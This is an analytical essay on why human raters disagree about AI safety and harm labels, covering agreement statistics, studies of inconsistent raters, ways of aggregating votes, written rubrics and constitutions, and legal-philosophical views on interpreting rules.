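To find out which labels were better for training, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts and changed only the labels. They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The average F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. When the training data also included the students' descriptions of what users wanted, it rose to 0.822.

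Labels with only moderate agreement trained a slightly better classifier than the labels they replaced. Ferrao and colleagues give no interval for this comparison, and the intervals they report for two of their other models extend about 0.012 on either side, as much as the first gain. F1 measures how well a classifier matches the benchmark's own labels, so "better" here means closer to other people's verdicts. The result is still enough to refute the rule that a developer should throw out labels whose kappa falls below some fixed standard.

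Such labels can be useful for two reasons. First, Ferrao and colleagues chose the prompts because they were hard, so the students' kappa describes their performance on the most doubtful part of the dataset and can't be compared directly with a kappa from ordinary prompts. Second, most of the students' disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

The other is that training can average out random mistakes. By the formula given earlier, two people would produce a kappa of 0.55 if each were right 87% of the time, with independent errors and equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts. When a model learns from many such labels, far more of them are right than wrong for any given kind of prompt, so its best prediction is usually right. Mistakes that all the raters share do not average out. The model learns them as if they were correct, and they raise kappa. A pool of raters with a common blind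 spot can therefore have a higher kappa than a pool of careful raters who make occasional random mistakes.

For the same reason, improving agreement is a poor goal in itself. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the weighted kappa of their single scores from 0.48 to 0.70 by removing the roughly 10% of items on which raters differed most, and they describe the remaining items as high-quality data. But removing those items would raise agreement regardless of the quality of the remaining labels. If Ferrao and colleagues had cleaned their data this way, they would have lost some of the cases they set out to collect. Whether to drop a disputed item, relabel it or leave it unchanged depends on why the raters differed, which kappa does not measure.

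## Why raters disagree and what each kind of disagreement calls for

A user tells an assistant that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The assistant talks kindly about the wonders of nature, then changes the subject by asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Raters disagreed about whether this reply was safe.

A rater who called the assistant's reply unsafe could have done so for any of four reasons. They may have misunderstood the task and judged the user's claim instead of the reply. They may have been unsure whether "unsafe" covers leaving a falsehood uncorrected. They may have had no opinion and picked an answer because the form required one. Or they may have understood the question and believed that an assistant should not humour false beliefs. All four produce the same label in the data. A developer should discard the mistaken label, reword the unclear instruction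 and give little weight to the answer with no opinion behind it, but these steps will not resolve the disagreement about how assistants should behave.

### Telling the four apart

Mistakes are the easiest cause of disagreement to catch, because some items have an answer that no attentive reader would miss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a few mistakes in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In one case, the chatbot only repeated the user's question word for word. One person scored this reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, and had probably not read it properly when giving the 47.

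Repeating items does not expose unclear wording, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady answers, and so will a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. An easier check is to rewrite the instruction and see whether the disagreement disappears. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn against pushing too hard for agreement. They describe researchers classifying television programmes by violence whose raters agreed closely, but only on a classification few viewers would accept, with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

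A developer can find answers with no settled opinion behind them by asking the same person the same question later, or in different words. A difference of values should persist when the question is repeated or reworded and when the instructions are clear, and it should fit the rater's other answers. Kraus and Kroll expect such differences in tasks that draw on people's beliefs and experience, such as spotting sexist language, but not in tasks like counting how often "Susan" appears in a document. Even a stable disagreement may be about facts, however. Two raters with identical values may judge the flat-Earth reply differently because they disagree about how often such beliefs lead to anything worse.

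### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that were hardly related. They seemed to have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI training data contains such answers too, and that developers should check whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

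- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers only because the task demands it.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater puts a judgement together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the setting.
- **Measurement artefact:** the rater was confused or not paying attention.
- **Genuine preference:** the rater has a real view, though it may be only partly formed.

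To apply this scheme, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical case of constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have found the answer balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

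We can infer little about harm labels from these proportions. The 44 cases include only people who contradicted themselves, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are among raters' answers overall. Eighteen of the cases were about greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and only four were about ethical or political questions. All 18 pleasantries counted as non-attitudes, but this was nearly automatic, because the coding depended on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such an exchange. The "Hello" scores could also differ because people in PRISM saw several models' replies to their opening message together, so they may have scored a plain greeting well beside worse replies and badly beside better ones.

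The test of wording is more relevant here because it uses ratings of harmfulness. They come from PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report 673 observations, each a pair of scores that one person gave to two similar prompts. All 673 come from seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which pairs meant the same and which prompt was worse in the others. For the three pairs judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 observations. For the other four, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one in 7.9% of the 392 observations. In total, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) were strong inconsistencies.

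In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both. But the whole group also scored the second request lower, averaging 65 against 80 for the first, perhaps because maximising power sounds like a normal goal for a power station. A rater misled by that wording has misjudged the danger, which is different from having no settled view of it.

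The appendix to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper indicates that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 11.3% of prompts, not the 18.6% for which the paper is best known. They repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 prompts and took a majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two percentages, although only the first comparison removes inconsistent raters.

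"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning here, based on comparing the spread of each rater's scores within a harm theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that rater's scores. For example, one rater might give 80 to both a mild and a severe prompt about weapons, and 20 to both a mild and a severe prompt about privacy. Another might give 20 to the mild prompt and 80 to the severe one in each theme. The first rater counts as perfectly consistent because their scores don't vary within themes, while the second counts as highly inconsistent, though many people would prefer the second rater's labels.

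This weakens the finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient. The less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points lower on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias harm labels towards permissiveness. But a strict rater who scores nearly everything in a harm theme close to 100 will show little spread, and so may count as consistent only because they are strict. Stricter labels also aren't necessarily more accurate. The paper doesn't train a reward model on the filtered labels, so it doesn't show whether filtering would improve one.

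Statistical models of rating data can already estimate each rater's error rate and leniency and each item's difficulty, so a statistician may object that no new scheme is needed. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but reply that the four types of disagreement need different treatment and that standard noise models struggle with errors that lean in one direction. The second point is weak, since a leniency term is designed to capture such errors. But they are right that the types matter. If everyone rates each item only once, no model can tell a random answer from a firm minority opinion. Asking raters to judge some items again can separate the two, and a richer noise model can then use the repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

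### What the prompt explains and what the rater explains

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PLURIHARMS* to study disagreement as information. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless (0) to plainly harmful (1). From these they selected 150, mostly near the middle of the scale, and 100 people in the United States each rated all 150. The raters also answered questions about their background, values, moral concerns and empathy.

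Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved child harm or crime, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. In a separate model, the raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and the more educated tended to rate them as less harmful. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits how much traits can explain, because the prompts vary so widely. Even so, knowing a rater's age, politics and schooling does little to help a developer predict how that person will rate a given prompt.

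Raters disagreed most about prompts written at harm levels between 0.4 and 0.8. One was a question about which objects appear most often in self-harm cases in the academic literature. Raters agreed more at the ends of the scale, so most disputes about harm won't show up in a dataset of obvious cases.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's other ratings than from the group's average. Li and colleagues gave the model one person's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores for the remaining 50. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they gave it the group's average scores instead, the error was 0.254.

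This is evidence that the disagreement in PluriHarms is not mainly random, since random answers would not help predict anything. But it does not establish that raters differ in their values, because a person who habitually uses the top of any scale is also predictable. A researcher could separate values from scoring habits by checking whether personalised predictions get the *order* of a person's ratings right, since a habit of scoring high does not change the order.

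### Working out a rater's rules from their labels

Raters cannot always explain their own judgements, and asking them to try is expensive. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead fit a small, readable model to each rater's labels, which they call an Annotator Policy Model. It takes four steps:

1. Make a list of concepts that bear on safety. For their first tests, GPT-4o picked out relevant words and phrases from a safety dataset, and after merging similar ones the researchers had 483 concepts.
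2. Mark each text with the concepts it contains. The mark is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not.
3. For each rater, fit a simple model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from those marks.
4. Compare the models to see which concepts or rules one rater uses and another doesn't.

The simple model comes in two versions. One adds up weights:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …))), with every w ≥ 0

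Here c is the mark for a concept, w is its weight for this rater, and b is a starting value, usually negative. Suppose b is −3 and the concepts "weapon" and "instructions" each have a weight of 2. A text with neither concept has a 5% chance of being labelled "unsafe", a text with one has a 27% chance, and a text with both has a 73% chance. The other version uses rules of the form "(weapon AND instructions) OR (slur AND threat)" and predicts "unsafe" if any bracket is true. Both versions treat a text as safe by default, unless it contains concepts that point to "unsafe".

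As a check, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts as a rater who considers weapons safe, and then as one who considers drugs safe. The fitted models recovered the difference. In tests, the fitted models also reproduced between 71% and 83% of five language models' own labels.

The researchers then studied human raters, using the part of DICES in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. These include the flat-Earth exchange, and Movva and colleagues used the same conversations to compare GPT-4 with human raters. For each rater, Oesterling and colleagues looked for rules that were missing from a model of safety experts' labels.

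Some raters labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the assistant responded well. These raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the assistant's reply. Others labeled a reply unsafe if the assistant changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the instructions did not settle how to label them, and a follow-up question can draw a user further into a harmful subject.

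To look for differences in values, the researchers fitted models to the majority verdicts of demographic groups. The model for millennials, unlike the one for older raters, had a rule against answering a false claim kindly and then changing the subject, which applies to the flat-Earth reply. When the assistant suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters called the conversation unsafe, while raters with no more than a high-school education called it safe. The groups might weigh caution differently, or they might disagree about how often a cough is serious. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

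Unclear wording and differences of values overlap as causes of disagreement. If an instruction doesn't specify whether a reply that changes the subject is good enough, a developer can add a sentence that does. But somebody has to decide which answer to write, and the raters who disagreed about the reply will disagree about that too.

In these models, no feature can count in a text's favour, so no weight or rule can directly express an excuse, such as when a rater accepts talk of weapons because it is part of a history lesson. Most groups had rules that picked out replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe, and Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's. Adding these rules can only make the combined policy stricter, so it would not help a minority that finds the majority too strict, such as drug users who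 want frank advice about dosage.

### One reply, five treatments

Suppose 100 people rate the flat-Earth reply, and 60 call it safe and 40 unsafe. The developer should look for mistakes first. If 25 of the 40 judged the user's claim instead of the reply, the split among the others is 60 to 15, or 80% to 20%. If instead all 100 understood the question and would answer the same way next month, the developer has at least five options.

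| Treatment | What the developer does | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Records "safe" | Training treats it like a reply that all 100 called safe |
| Training on the spread | Records 0.6 | The model learns that about 60% of people would call it safe |
| Chosen jury | Decides who sits on a jury and predicts their votes | Safe or unsafe, depending on the jury |
| Personalised models | Predicts each user's own verdict | Safe for some users and unsafe for others |
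| Abstaining | Records no verdict, or has the assistant present both views | Neither side wins, but the assistant still has to say something |

Majority vote makes sense when the question has one right answer and the raters' errors are independent, but here it discards the views of 40 people who made no error.

Training on the full spread of ratings preserves how much raters disagree. If 60% of raters call an item "safe", the logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit reward models is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance that a rater will say "safe". With only the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%.

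Much of this benefit can disappear when the developer uses the scores to train an assistant. Suppose the same people compare changing the subject with gently correcting the user, and they split 60–40 in favour of changing the subject. A reward model fitted to their votes scores that reply higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The difference is small, but reinforcement learning favours whichever reply scores higher, so the assistant may change the subject in nearly every such conversation, even though 40% of the raters preferred the correction.

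The winner can also depend on which other replies the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a long lecture on astronomy as a third option. The 60 raters rank changing the subject first, the correction second and the lecture last. The 40 rank the correction first, the lecture second and changing the subject last. If everyone compares every pair, changing the subject gets 60 votes against each of the other replies, for a total of 120. The correction gets 40 against changing the subject and 100 against the lecture, for a total of 140. The reward model now scores the correction highest, even though no rater ranked the lecture first or changed their mind about the other two replies.

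Counting wins in this way is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites research showing that human-feedback training follows this rule implicitly when raters differ in ways the data does not record. Few developers chose it on purpose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that they should choose a rule deliberately, with help from the field that studies voting rules, because ad hoc methods risk marginalising whole groups. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so developers have to choose which condition to give up.

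In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts how each individual rater would vote, and the developer explicitly chooses who sits on the jury. Suppose that in a pool of 100 raters, 56 of the 80 who are over 45 call the flat-Earth reply safe, but only 4 of the 20 younger raters do. A jury with the same age mix as the pool will tend to call the reply safe. A jury of six older and six younger people would be expected to cast 5.4 votes for "safe" and 6.6 for "unsafe". Although the method can't determine which jury is right, it lets people see and challenge the jury's make-up, which is an improvement on a pool whose make-up nobody chose.

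Personalised models avoid choosing between conflicting judgements by giving each user the reply that suits them. This works well when only the user is affected, as with how bluntly the assistant corrects them, but badly when the reply may hurt someone else. A husband who sees nothing wrong with reading his wife's messages would get an assistant that agrees with him, and his wife would have no say.

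Abstaining is often not neutral. If the developer drops the item, the assistant will still respond to people who think the Earth is flat, using whatever it learned from similar cases. If the assistant refuses whenever people disagree, that favors those who wanted a refusal. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a more attractive proposal for conversations about contested values. The assistant should make the disagreement visible, hold its own view under pressure, and let the user see whether it changed its mind for a reason or merely to please. That suits a question about euthanasia better than the flat-Earth exchange, where presenting both views would misrepresent the facts.

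How best to handle the disagreement therefore depends on what the 40 object to and who would bear the consequences. If the dispute is over tone, the model can adapt to each user's preference. When other people could be hurt, a jury that includes them has a better claim to decide the label than the average rater or the user.

### Moral verdicts and reasonable disagreement

Researchers first tried training on the spread of moral verdicts several years before it became a topic in safety work. For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from other users. In one story, a man closed his door on a salesman before the salesman had said a word, and all seven verdicts went against the salesman. Users disagreed about other stories, and the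 researchers trained their models to predict how the verdicts were divided as well as which was most common.

Lourie and colleagues noticed that a prediction of 0.6 is ambiguous. It can be a confident estimate that 60% of people would take one side, or a 60% chance that everyone would. To separate these meanings, they had the model output a positive number for each possible verdict. With two verdicts, outputs of 60 and 40 are a confident prediction that the community divides somewhere near 60–40. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same average, but they mean the community is probably close to unanimous, with the side uncertain. A developer might present both sides in the first case and collect more labels in the second.

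The data limits how well a model can learn this. The median story had eight verdicts, and with that many, an evenly divided community would produce a split of 6–2 or wider 29% of the time. The verdicts also come only from people who read that forum. Lourie and colleagues set out to predict a community's norms, and treated which norms to build into a system as a separate question.

Developers who train an assistant on moral labels have to answer that separate question. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that none of the usual methods answers it acceptably. Their argument concerns systems that make controversial decisions on a large scale, such as allocating donor organs, and runs roughly as follows:

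1. Such a system is acceptable only if everyone it affects has some good reason to accept its decisions.
2. A person who disagrees with a decision can have a good reason to accept it if the system is likely to be morally right, or if a legitimate political procedure produced it.
3. When reasonable people disagree, crowdsourced labels, human feedback and written constitutions provide neither reason.

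So people who reasonably disagree with these systems' decisions have no good reason to accept them. Schuster and Kilov call a moral outlook "reasonable" if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and individual rights.

The third premise needs the most defence. A system trained on clear photographs of Barack Obama can learn to recognise him in blurred ones, and engineers can check that it does because they know who is in the pictures. A system might likewise learn to extend moral judgement from easy cases to hard ones, but nobody has an independent answer key for the hard ones. If most raters wrongly think that the young matter more than the old, the system will learn their mistake, and no test will reveal it.

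Schuster and Kilov also argue that the labels do not amount to a vote. In a referendum on whether past drug use should affect a patient's place in the queue for a liver, people know what they are voting for and can argue about it beforehand. Raters who judge thousands of separate cases do not know what policy will result or how their own answers will affect it.

A constitution, meaning a list of written principles for training a model, has the advantage that people can read it, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains why that may not be enough. A constitution might include "be helpful" and "be harmless" without specifying how to weigh them, though the two conflict in every request for useful but dangerous information. The model learns some weighting during training, which even its developers can't inspect. Writing a better list runs into the original problem of disagreement, because,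 as *Against Coercion* (2026) observes, even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists don't agree on any one list.

One reply is that the argument sets too high a standard for legitimacy. Voters in a general election do not know exactly which policies will follow or how their own votes will affect them, and most people still accept the result. Legislatures also hand difficult decisions to agencies whose reasoning few citizens could follow. If a legislature authorised a labelling procedure and courts could review its results, the procedure might gain legitimacy from them. This is a good defence of such an arrangement, but it does not apply to a company that hired its own raters and answers to nobody about them.

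Another reply is that the first premise is itself controversial. It holds that everyone should have a reason to accept a decision, but some reasonable people think a correct decision needs no one's acceptance, and others think no decision about organs could ever satisfy everyone. If reasonable disagreement defeats a rule for organs, it seems to defeat the premise too. Schuster and Kilov could weaken the premise and ask only that developers give people better reasons than they do now. They could then still object to the existing methods, but could no longer conclude that those methods fail outright.

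The argument is also limited to moral controversies, and many harm labels are not controversial once people know the facts. Reasonable people agree, for example, that an assistant shouldn't give a suicidal person in Lisbon a phone number that doesn't work there. An assistant's answer to one user also differs from a rule for allocating donor livers, because the user can ignore the answer or ask elsewhere. That difference shrinks as more people rely on the same few assistants, and it doesn't apply to third parties, who can't ignore an answer they don't know about.

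Better methods of combining opinions still depend on moral judgement. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views cannot replace this judgement and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. Whether the flat-Earth reply counted as safe, for example, depended on who sat on the jury and whether the comparison included a lecture that nobody ranked first. Both were moral choices, and most training data has no record of who made them.

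## Written rubrics and the discretion they leave

A written rubric puts some of those choices on paper, where anyone can read and dispute them. It also lets a developer justify a label on the grounds that raters applied the text correctly, whether or not they are wise or representative. But the text may settle only part of the label and leave raters to decide the rest, and its author may have had no special claim to set the standard.

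### From one sentence to a scored list

The shortest rubrics are a single sentence, such as "choose the less harmful response". A grader given that sentence, the Lisbon user's message and the two replies has to use its own interpretation of harm to output "A" or "B". A human rater has to do the same.

A constitution is a list of such sentences. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses the list twice. First, a model answers a provocative prompt, a copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises it. After several rounds with new principles, developers train the model on the revised answers. The resulting model then writes pairs of answers, and a grader labels each pair by judging which answer better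 follows another randomly chosen principle.

The grader is given one principle at a time, so it never weighs one against another. When one response in a pair is more helpful and the other is more cautious, the label depends on which principle is drawn. Over many draws, the side with more principles on the list wins more often. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models. Separate rules cover overall threats to humanity, existential risks and long-term risks. If every rule is equally likely to be drawn, the concern these rules share gets about three times the weight of a concern listed once, even if nobody intended that.

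Model specifications are longer and closer to a company manual. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 list with a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles.

Ranking and explanation settle some conflicts that a bare list leaves open, but not all. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and compared the answers of twelve leading models. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed most. It also found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording and guidance too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones. *Mind the Gap*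 (2026) notes that such failures appear even among models trained on the same specification.

At the far end of the range, a rubric covers one prompt. It lists criteria with weights, a grader answers yes or no to each, and arithmetic does the rest. A rubric for the Lisbon message might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs the user to help they can reach from Portugal | +3 | No | Yes |
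| Responds to the user's distress with sympathy | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers to help find a local crisis line | +1 | No | Yes |
| Describes methods of self-harm | −3 | No | No |

If a response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids, A earns 5 of the 9 available points and B earns all 9. The grader's questions are now narrow, and much of the discretion has passed to the rubric's author. The author had to think of Portugal when writing the questions, and to decide that reachable help is worth one point more than sympathy.

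### What detailed guidelines achieve

Röttger and colleagues tested how much detail a rubric needs before people apply it the same way. They took 200 Twitter posts from an older hate-speech dataset, choosing only posts that had split the three original raters two to one. The majority had called half of these posts hateful. They then randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20, and each group labelled all 200 posts.

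| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rubric | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Full written guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One sentence | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The group with the short definition was told to apply a standard that defined hate speech as abuse targeting a protected group or its members for belonging to it. These raters agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The word "abusive" leaves about as much to a rater's judgment as "hateful" does. Asking raters to be objective therefore achieves little until the developer has written down most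 of the standard. A one-line instruction to pick the less harmful response is much closer to the short definition than to the full guidelines.

The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people shared a standard, but not that the standard was correct. A guideline that defined hate speech as any post with an exclamation mark would probably produce a higher kappa.

The published figures also imply that the group with the detailed rubric put only about 17% of its labels in one category, presumably "hateful". Since the original majorities had called half the posts hateful, at least a third of the group's labels must contradict them. We can't judge which set of labels is better from agreement within the group.

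The high kappa does support the claim that a post breaks this policy. When raters working separately read a policy the same way, their agreement is decent evidence that the label follows from it. To claim that the post is hateful, the developer has to defend the policy. Röttger and colleagues accept this, describing such labelling as a way to encode "one specific belief". They see it as an advantage that outsiders can read the belief and challenge it. They also warn that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement.

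### When principles conflict or give no answer

Lawyers use "discretion" to mean the room that rules leave to a judge. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measure the equivalent in preference data. For each pair of responses, they go through a list of principles and ask separately which response follows each one better, allowing the answer "neither". A pair is a case of *consensus* if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, *conflict* if two principles favour different responses, and *indifference* if no principle favours either.

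In one example from the harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues released, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix it. Principles about the common good and about not posing as a professional adviser favour the first reply, while principles about being helpful and non-threatening favour the second. The human rater and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first, but DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

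Even when all the principles favor the same reply, whether that reply is better can depend on a fact that none of them mentions. Buyl and colleagues give an example in which the principles all favor "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number". But the vaguer reply is better for a user in Lisbon, where the number is 112.

The researchers applied 21 principles to the test portions of that dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, using GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of response pairs, and each principle on its own favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs. When there was consensus among the principles, human raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in Bai and colleagues' data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they went against it in 14.4% of cases for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety.

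Buyl and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which is too harsh. Bai and colleagues' raters never saw the 21 principles and were allowed to use their own intuitions. A consensus can also rest on a single principle. If 20 principles favour neither response and the one about professional advice slightly favours one, a rater who picks the other for a good reason has still made an "arbitrary" choice. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's reading of the principles, which is why GPT-4o's own choices between responses went against it less than 1% of the time. The 28.9% therefore includes raters' errors, GPT-4o's errors and choices based on considerations missing from the list. Even so, a developer could not adopt these principles afterwards to justify the existing labels, because the labels contradict them too often.

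To find out how raters rank principles in practice, the researchers count how often raters side with one principle when it conflicts with another, then fit a weight to each principle using the logistic formula that developers use for reward models. In Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom. No principle won every time, so the labels contain only a rough order of priority, which nobody wrote down or approved.

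Reward models trained on the labels learned much of the raters' ranking of principles. On Bai and colleagues' data, two of them ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The assistants that the researchers trained with these reward models differed on 71% and 44%. Buyl and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning fails to pass on the raters' priorities. However, the assistants had differed almost as much before this training, and the researchers tested them by asking which response was better, not by examining what they wrote. One assistant went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so its choices may reveal little about the priorities in its own answers.

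### One rule, several readings

Readers can disagree about a single rule even when no other rule conflicts with it. He et al. rewrote each of their 56 constitutional rules as a requirement beginning "Your response must" and had five graders judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 rules, at least one grader dissented in more than half the conversations. Graders disagreed in over 85% of conversations on two rules, one requiring a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

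Graders may disagree about whether a plain pancake recipe complies with the second rule. One may pass it because nothing in it is selfish, and another may fail it because it doesn't indicate the desire the rule describes. Some of the disagreement is probably about whether the rule applies at all, since most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe don't want a statement about humanity. Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies, as He and colleagues point out.

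Courts have developed standard ways to read unclear laws. Textualists keep close to the words, while purposivists ask what the law was for. The researchers turned these approaches, and ten narrower legal conventions, into instructions for the graders, and tested them on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had caused most disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

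Here p is the share of graders who give each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all graders agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A split of nine to three gives 0.81.

On all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when graders had no instruction on how to read the rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

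Telling graders how to read a rule can make them agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that the reading is right, so the choice of reading needs a separate justification. Narrow and broad readings sometimes led to opposite verdicts on the same response. Without instructions on which to use, the graders usually leaned towards the broad reading, though most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A developer could tell all the graders to use the narrow reading or all to use the broad one, and either instruction might raise agreement while producing different labels.

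He and colleagues also tried rewording the rules. One language model proposed new wordings, another judged conversations under each of the twelve interpretive instructions, and the procedure favoured wordings that reduced disagreement. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty was changed to say that responses must not "promote or condone" them. For a rule about minimising overall threats to humanity, it fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

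Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and He and colleagues selected revisions that most of the seven thought had not substantially changed the meaning. But the new rule on torture is easier to satisfy. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a strict reader would fail it under the old rule, while nearly everyone would pass it under the new one. A neutral response to a user who praises a torturer breaks the old rule but arguably satisfies the new one. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting can shift meaning, and one version of their method penalises large edits. However, changing a few words can still alter what a rule requires. Entropy also can't distinguish a rule that every response satisfies from one that no response can satisfy, because it is zero for both.

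### Rules for reading rules

Telling graders how to read a rule invites an old philosophical objection, which runs as follows:

1. A written rule settles a case only once somebody has decided how to read it.
2. An instruction for reading the rule is itself a written rule.
3. That instruction therefore needs a reading too, and so does any further instruction.

If this is right, no collection of written rules can determine a label by itself.

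Each clarification of a written rule settles some cases and raises new ones. For example, "do not help with illegal activity" doesn't specify whose law applies when a user wants software to get around internet censorship in a country that bans such software. The developer might add that "illegal" means illegal where the user is. It is then still unclear whether the rule covers a user who is only passing through the country, or one who lives where the ban exists but nobody has enforced it for years.

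Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known version of the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to continue a series by adding two. On reaching 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. Wittgenstein rejected the first premise rather than conclude that rules are useless. People trained in a practice usually follow its rules without interpreting them, as drivers do when they stop at a red light, and other people's corrections help fix what counts as going on in the same way.

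In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty in borderline cases "open texture", and thought that a judge who decides such a case has to make a choice that the law doesn't dictate.

Ronald Dworkin replied that judges are less free than this. In 1889, New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the law on wills made no exception for murderers. The court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles bind judges even where the rules give no clear answer. He thought a hard case normally has a right answer, which judges find by weighing the principles.

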